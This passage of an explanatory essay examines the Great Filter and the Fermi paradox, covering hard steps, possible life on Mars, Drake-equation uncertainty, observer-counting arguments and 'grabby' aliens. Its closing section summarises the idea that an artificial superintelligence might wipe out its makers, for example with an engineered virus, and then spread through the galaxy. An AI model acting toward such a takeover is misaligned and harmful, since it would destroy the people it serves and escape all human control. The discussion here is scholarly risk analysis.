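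Oxygen explains less about the earliest steps, because life began before there was any oxygen in the air, and photosynthesis produced it. For these steps Mills and colleagues suggest other limits, such as meteorite impacts and hot oceans, but geologists disagree about how hot the early oceans were. They also accept that Earth's starting conditions or the rise of oxygen may have been improbable, so there could still be an early filter. They propose to test the hard-steps model, which they do not claim to have disproved, by studying the atmospheres of other Earth-like planets. If there are no hard steps, oxygen and signs of technology should both be common on the older planets.

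Hanson inferred the Great Filter from the absence of visible colonization, and used the hard-steps model to argue that most of the filter is behind us. Mills and colleagues are therefore only partly right to say that the filter depends on that model. If there are no hard steps, the filter is more likely to lie ahead, unless civilizations seldom expand or are difficult to see. The evidence for an easier evolutionary history therefore somewhat supports Leslie's assumption that intelligence evolves easily.

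### Bostrom on a filter ahead of us

In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) adopted Hanson's term and argued that a late filter would have to stop nearly every civilization. Like Tipler, he thought that self-replicating machines launched by a single civilization could colonize the galaxy quickly.

This rules out many familiar disasters. A collapse like Rome's would delay expansion by only a few centuries or millennia, and a species on a planet billions of years older than Earth could collapse a thousand times and still have reached us long ago. Asteroids and supervolcanoes might end a civilization permanently, but they strike at random, so some civilizations would escape. Bostrom thought the most likely late filter was a technology that virtually every advanced civilization discovers and that almost always leads to disaster. Leslie's physics experiment that destroys everything around it would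 fit this description, if such an experiment is possible.

A late filter need not mean extinction. Bostrom included any catastrophe that permanently limits what a species can become, such as a totalitarian regime that can never be overthrown. Mills and colleagues mention another possibility, borrowed from science fiction, in which an older species suppresses any newcomer that tries to spread. Either would explain why we see no alien civilizations without requiring the human extinction that Leslie called Doom Soon.

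Bostrom argued that if the filter lies ahead, we have no reason to think we will be luckier than other species at our stage. He also argued that we cannot infer from having come this far that the earlier steps were easy. Like Leslie, he pointed out that every observer lives where intelligence evolved. If the universe has enough planets, this would be true even if intelligence evolved on only one in a million billion.

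### Life on Mars

A second origin of life would be better evidence, because we could have looked for it and found nothing. Bostrom hoped that Mars would prove sterile, because if life had started independently on two planets of one solar system, it must have started millions of times across the galaxy, and its origin could not be the main part of the filter.

The table uses invented priors and assumes that, if life starts easily, there is an even chance that it started on Mars.

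| Where most of the filter lies | Prior | After finding independent microbes | After learning Mars was always sterile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The origin of life | 50% | about 0% | 67% |
| A later step in our past | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| Ahead of us | 20% | 40% | 13% |

Finding microbes that evolved independently would double the probability of a late filter in this example, but most of the filter would probably still be behind us. More complex fossils would be worse news, because they would rule out more past steps as the filter. Bostrom thought that finding an independently evolved vertebrate would make it very probable that most of the filter lies ahead.

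This reasoning holds only if life began independently in both places. Hanson discussed the problem after scientists reported possible traces of life in a Martian meteorite in 1996. He noted that if life had begun on one planet and travelled to the other, we would know little more than before. Life might also have begun elsewhere before the solar system existed and then spread here. The earliest steps could then have taken perhaps ten billion years, so they could have been harder than Earth's history alone would allow.

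The most promising evidence so far of life on Mars comes from NASA's Perseverance rover. In July 2024 it examined and drilled a sample from a rock called Cheyava Falls, in an ancient river valley leading into Jezero Crater. Hurowitz, Tice and colleagues (2025), in *Redox-driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater, Mars*, describe mudstone that contains organic carbon and pale spots up to a millimetre wide with dark rims. The rims are rich in iron phosphate, probably the mineral vivianite, and the centres contain an iron sulfide, probably greigite. Both seem to have formed after the mud settled, in reactions that involved the organic matter. On Earth, microbes that use iron and sulfate to get energy from organic matter can produce the same minerals.

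Chemistry without life might also explain the spots. Some organic compounds can convert iron into the required form at temperatures as low as 10 °C, although nobody knows whether the rock contains those compounds. The sulfide is harder to explain. Without microbes, organic matter converts sulfate into sulfide extremely slowly below about 150 °C, and the rocks show no clear sign of having been that hot. Volcanic gases could have supplied sulfide from elsewhere, but the rover had found no evidence of a source.

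Hurowitz and colleagues call the find a "potential biosignature", meaning that life may have produced it but more study is needed to tell. In JPL's *NASA Says Mars Rover Discovered Potential Biosignature Last Year* (2025), the mission's project scientist, Katie Stack Morgan, said that non-biological explanations were less likely but the team could not rule them out.

The rover's later results strengthened the evidence for organic matter but not necessarily for life. In June 2026, Thompson (2026) reported in *NASA Mars rover finds record-breaking trove of organic molecules* that the rover's data had confirmed large, complex carbon molecules in the same formation. Two mudstones yielded hundreds of detections, according to Gohd (2026) in *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?*. But life and ordinary chemistry can both produce such molecules, and Inyama (2026) reported in *A Mars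 rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* that only samples returned to Earth could settle their origin.

Proof of ancient Martian microbes would not be enough for Bostrom's argument, which also requires that they originated separately from life on Earth. Hurowitz and colleagues do not discuss whether they would have, and mineral spots alone could hardly show it. Scientists would need evidence that Martian life was too different from ours to share an ancestor, and that evidence may not have survived billions of years. If the spots formed without life, that would be only slightly reassuring, because one lifeless rock cannot show that Mars was always sterile.

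## Rare life, observer counting and the search for a late filter

The silence needs explaining only if we had good reason to expect other civilizations. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that we never had such a reason, because people who use the Drake equation usually understate their uncertainty.

### Uncertainty in the Drake equation

The usual method is to multiply together one best guess for each factor. Sandberg and colleagues used an invented example to show the problem with this. Suppose nine factors determine the chance of a civilization arising around a star, and all we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations. The chance that it has none is then about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

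If one instead draws each factor at random from its range and repeats the calculation many times, about 21 per cent of the galaxies are empty. The average is still 100 civilizations, but a few very crowded galaxies account for much of it, and the median is only about nine. Multiplying best guesses leaves out the cases where several factors are small together and the product is tiny.

Published estimates of N, the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy, run from 0.0003 to 100 million. Sandberg and colleagues then picked each factor in the real equation at random from the values that researchers had proposed for it. The median of N was 100, but N was below 1 in 30 per cent of cases, which they counted as cases where we are alone in the galaxy.

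Sandberg and colleagues thought even this understated the uncertainty, especially about the origin of life. Nobody knows how much suitable chemistry a young planet offers, how long it lasts, or how often it produces something that can evolve. They put the combined uncertainty at 200 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) or more. They used a bell curve centred, optimistically, on one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The table gives their results before and after accounting for different observations.

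| Observation | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilizations around 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilizations in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No lasting settlement has ever reached our neighbourhood | 99.6% | 85% |

The last observation is close to Hart's Fact A. It lowers the median estimate for the fraction of habitable planets with life from 0.64 to 3 × 10⁻³⁸, but leaves the median lifetime of a civilization at about a million years. The product of all the factors must be small to explain the silence, and the probability that life originates could be far lower than any other factor. Sandberg and colleagues concluded that the silence mainly supports rare life and is only very weak evidence about whether humans will soon go extinct.

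This is a serious problem for Leslie's 2002 argument, which began by assuming that intelligence evolves easily. But the result depends almost entirely on one judgement about chemistry. Even with the most optimistic published values for every other factor, uncertainty about how often life begins is enough to give a 41 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledged that their conclusion could change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding life on Mars that began independently would narrow it a great deal.

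### Counting possible observers

Sandberg and colleagues asked how probable an empty sky is, but not how probable it is that anyone like us would exist to see it. Under the self-indication assumption, one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, and this changes both of Leslie's arguments.

The self-indication assumption cancels the doomsday argument. In the earlier example with totals of 200 billion or 200 trillion humans, birth rank favoured the smaller total by a factor of 1,000 and raised its probability from 5 to 98 per cent. But the larger total includes 1,000 times as many people, so the assumption multiplies its odds by 1,000. The two factors cancel, and the probability of a short future returns to 5 per cent. Olum credits the philosopher Dennis Dieks with the idea.

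Olum defended it with a thought experiment that Leslie and Bostrom had also discussed. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom would put the probability of heads at 99 per cent, because only one in a hundred people would be in those rooms after tails. Olum would put it at 50 per cent, because ten people would be in those rooms either way.

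He compared two experiments. In one, the experimenter picks subjects at random from a large pool, so you are a hundred times more likely to take part if she needs a thousand people than if she needs ten. In the other, she has guaranteed you a place however many people she needs. Leslie's answer is right only for the second experiment. Olum objected that the guarantee cannot cover everyone. If she needs a thousand people, at most ten of them could have had one, yet all of them should be able to reason the same way. Greenberg had made a similar point about human births.

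The best-known objection to the self-indication assumption is Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two equally plausible theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. When they are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories, a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the one with more observers is already a trillion times more likely to be true. Anyone who accepts the assumption seems bound to agree with the philosopher. In *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, Ćirković judged several arguments for the assumption flawed or inconclusive.

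### Grace's argument for a late filter

The assumption has the opposite effect on the argument from silence. If the early steps are easy, many planets reach our stage, so there are many observers in our position. The sky can then be silent only if almost none of them expand visibly. Katja Grace developed this argument in her 2010 thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, which applied three rival principles of observer counting to Hanson's filter. Two of them always raised the estimated risk of human extinction, and the third, the self-sampling assumption, did so in most of the cases she examined.

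In the earlier example with three hypotheses, the silence alone raised the probability of self-destruction from 20 to 33 per cent. The self-indication assumption can have a much larger effect, because under it we multiply each prior by the number of civilizations that would see a silent sky. If intelligence is rare, that number is one. If a million species arise, it is still one if they last, since only the first sees silence, but it is a million if they all destroy themselves quickly.

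| Hypothesis | Prior | Civilizations seeing a silent sky | Prior × number | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is rare | 40% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.0002% |
| Common and lasting | 40% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.0002% |
| Common and self-destroying | 20% | 1 million | 200,000 | 99.9996% |

Even someone who initially gave self-destruction a probability of one in a million would end up at about 50 per cent. Uncertainty about the origin of life is no longer very reassuring, because the cases in which life is rare have too few observers to affect the result much.

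In *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, Grace explained why self-indication affects the two arguments so differently. Every possible human history contains exactly one person with your birth rank, so a longer future adds only people you know you are not. But we do not know how many civilizations on other planets have reached our stage, and each additional one adds people who might be you. Someone who accepts self-indication must therefore give up the doomsday argument but gets a far stronger argument from silence. Leslie, who rejected self-indication, could keep both arguments but could not use Grace's reasoning to strengthen the argument from silence.

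The example exaggerates the case for self-destruction by leaving out other ways for a million civilizations to be silent. They might survive for a long time without leaving home, or expand undetectably. If undetected survival also started at 20 per cent, and rarity at 20 per cent, undetected survival and self-destruction would each end at about 50 per cent, because self-indication favours galaxies with many silent civilizations, whatever the reason for their silence.

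### Timing and simulations

Stuart Armstrong, who had at first accepted Grace's argument, raised two objections in *SIA won't doom you*. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, so only observers at our stage at about the present time share our evidence. Self-indication therefore suggests that many civilizations like ours exist now, but not that many came before us, and only the failure of earlier ones would be a warning. Perhaps life everywhere needed billions of years to get started, and a galaxy full of young civilizations is about to expand.

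Grace replied that the argument only has to cover the past and present, because a filter that has been stopping civilizations at our stage until now has probably not just disappeared. This is a good answer unless civilizations began to appear very suddenly. Colonizing the galaxy might take only about a million years, so Armstrong's alternative works only if almost every civilization reached our stage within roughly that time.

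Armstrong also objected that the result depends on the priors. He described sets of possible worlds for which self-indication leaves the odds of an early or late filter unchanged, or makes an early one more likely. Grace answered that one could neutralize ordinary evidence in the same way, by assuming that the less favoured worlds are larger. Armstrong still expected self-indication to slightly increase the risk of doom once someone had worked through a reasonable range of priors.

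Computer simulations raise a stranger objection. In *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, an article based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, Xu pointed out that a civilization that spread across many galaxies might be able to simulate enormous numbers of people at our stage. If it produced a trillion times as many of them as planets do, self-indication would favour such expansion by a trillion to one. We would then conclude that we are probably living in a simulation, and we would have no strong evidence for a late filter in the world outside it.

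Anyone who accepts Grace's reasoning has trouble rejecting this step, since both depend on counting observers in our apparent position. But the step offers only limited reassurance. If we assume that we are not in a simulation, the simulated observers drop out of the count and the argument for a late filter applies again. If we are in one, whoever runs it may have little reason to keep supplying the computation while we colonize a simulated galaxy.

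### Olson and Ord on human survival

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, apply self-indication to a model in which some civilizations spread from galaxy to galaxy. In the model, *q* is the fraction of civilizations at our stage that go on to do this, and *v* is the speed at which they spread. They divide the prior probability of each value of *q* by *q*, and of each value of *v* by *v*³, and then rescale the results.

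Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that 1 per cent or 50 per cent of civilizations at our stage will expand. Dividing by *q* multiplies the first probability by 100 and the second by 2, so the 1 per cent figure becomes 98 per cent likely. If few civilizations expand, many can arise without filling the universe, which leaves more room for observers like us. Slow expansion also leaves more room, and the speed is cubed because the volume a civilization occupies grows with the cube of its speed. Someone who initially thought a tenth and nine tenths of the speed of light equally likely should become 99.9 per cent confident of the lower speed.

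More astronomy would not improve the estimate for survival. A perfect survey that found no expanding civilizations would completely reverse the change to *v* but leave *q* unchanged. A survey can measure only how common expanding civilizations are, not whether they are rare because few civilizations reach our stage or because few of those that do go on to expand. Olson and Ord also found that one cannot attribute the pessimism to harmless causes, such as a preference for staying at home. If expansion requires a civilization first to survive and then to choose to expand, the rule lowers the probability of both. The estimate would return to its original value only if we successfully began our own expansion, when we would no longer need the warning.

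Toby Ord also co-wrote *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, which called pessimism about human survival based on the silence "unfounded". The two papers differ mainly because only Olson and Ord used self-indication. They also suggested a way to test it. If self-indication is right, very fast spacecraft should prove surprisingly impractical, and projects such as Breakthrough Starshot, which aimed to send a tiny probe to a nearby star at a fifth of the speed of light, should run into unexpected difficulties. Success at much higher speeds would count against their reasoning and its gloomy result for *q*. Failure would be weaker evidence, because a difficult project can fail for many ordinary reasons.

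### Civilizations that fill the universe

Leslie thought it too extraordinary that humans should be the first of a million species. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, gave a different reason to think we are early. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly two thousand times as long. If intelligence requires several hard steps, most of it should appear on planets that have had much more time than Earth. They calculated that if planets can stay habitable for over a trillion years, humans are usually among the first 1 per cent of advanced species to appear. If planets can stay habitable for only 10 billion years and there are six hard steps, we would still be in about the first 11 per cent.

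Their explanation is that expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe, after which nobody else can evolve in empty space. We seem early only if we compare ourselves with later species that this deadline will prevent from existing.

Hanson and colleagues call such civilizations "grabby". They assume that each one spreads in every direction at the same constant speed, visibly changes the space it occupies, and never dies out or withdraws unless another displaces it. The model needs three numbers. They estimate how steeply the rate of new civilizations rises with time from the number of hard steps, taking six as a middle value. They estimate roughly how common grabby civilizations are by treating the present as a typical date for one to begin.

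Hanson and colleagues infer the third number, the speed, from the silence. If these civilizations spread slowly, we should see huge altered regions in the sky. At nearly the speed of light, they would arrive soon after the first light from their expansion, so most of those near enough for us to see would already be here, and we would not have evolved. Hanson and colleagues conclude that the civilizations travel at more than half the speed of light, already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and could meet our descendants in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

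In this model the sky is silent even though the most important civilizations never die. Hanson and colleagues assume that every grabby civilization starts as a quiet one, so the number of quiet, short-lived civilizations, which Leslie's argument needs, depends on how rarely quiet ones become grabby. We can expect even one other quiet civilization in the entire history of our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 become grabby. To expect one that is active now, the chance must be below about one in ten million, assuming that each lasts a million years.

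If all of Leslie's million species had lived in our galaxy, a civilization's chance of expanding would have to be around one in ten billion. Respondents to a Twitter poll by one of the paper's authors gave humanity a median chance of about 1 in 2.5. The poll is not evidence of our actual chances, but people who share that optimism should expect our galaxy to have had no civilizations before us. Either there were very few quiet civilizations, in which case Leslie's dead civilizations mostly never existed, or our prospects of expansion are very poor.

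Hanson and colleagues cannot choose between these from the silence alone, and the choice again depends on how one counts observers. They note that the self-indication assumption favours more quiet civilizations for each grabby one, which is the pessimistic answer. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Hanson and colleagues' own calculations implicitly use the self-sampling assumption. Our early date is also less puzzling if Mills and colleagues are right that there may have been no hard steps.

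### Artificial intelligence as the filter

To explain the silence, a late filter must stop both a species at our stage and any intelligent species that evolves after it on the same planet. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson argued that Earth may support life for another 1.5 billion years, and that the last hard step probably happened more than half a billion years ago. If a war killed every human, or even most animals, another intelligent species could evolve in the time left, and expansion would only be delayed. Biological warfare, the danger Leslie emphasised most, is therefore a poor explanation of the silence, however serious a threat it is to us. Hanson thought that a world government determined to prevent expansion forever might be about as likely a filter as a disaster that killed nearly everything.

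Artificial intelligence raises a similar difficulty, because the machines may survive their makers. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposed that civilizations develop artificial superintelligence before they can settle other planets. A superintelligent system might then wipe out its makers, for example with an engineered virus. Less advanced systems controlling weapons might start a nuclear war earlier. A species with self-sufficient colonies could survive a disaster on one planet, but Garrett expected such colonies to take many decades or centuries to build, while superintelligence might take only a few decades.

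Garrett estimated that civilizations remain detectable for only 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the other factors, the Drake equation gives the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy as about 0.01 times that lifetime in years, or one or two at a time. He argued that radio searches would easily miss so few.

That explains why we hear no signals, but not why nobody has colonized the galaxy. His figures imply that a new civilization appears about once a century, or 50 million in the last 5 billion years. All of those civilizations, and any machines they built, must have failed to spread. Garrett himself remarked that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy. A nuclear war might destroy both the machines and their makers, but a superintelligence that killed its makers and survived could still colonize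 the galaxy.

Such a takeover could be common only if the machines usually stayed near where they were built, soon stopped working or were hard to see. The extra risk that Olson and Ord found does not obviously apply to a machine takeover either. Their *q* is the chance that a civilization at our stage leads to cosmic expansion, and it includes expansion by machines that replaced us and then spread between galaxies.

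Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, argued that falling birth rates could end humanity and other civilizations, with machines increasingly doing the work of the missing people. He reasoned that if machines never become conscious, they will remain tools and stop working once their users are gone. But a machine does not obviously need to be conscious to copy itself and travel to another star. Depopulation would also have to be nearly universal, but any group that kept having large families would gradually make up more of the population.

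*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) considered the possibility that civilizations that survive the development of AI do send machines through the galaxy, but that the machines use too little energy for us to notice from a distance. The lack of galaxy-wide engineering would then rule out only expansion that uses enough energy for us to detect. Astronomers could test the idea by looking for faint signs of technology and for objects left in our own solar system, including on the Moon, where they could start with existing images from lunar orbiters.
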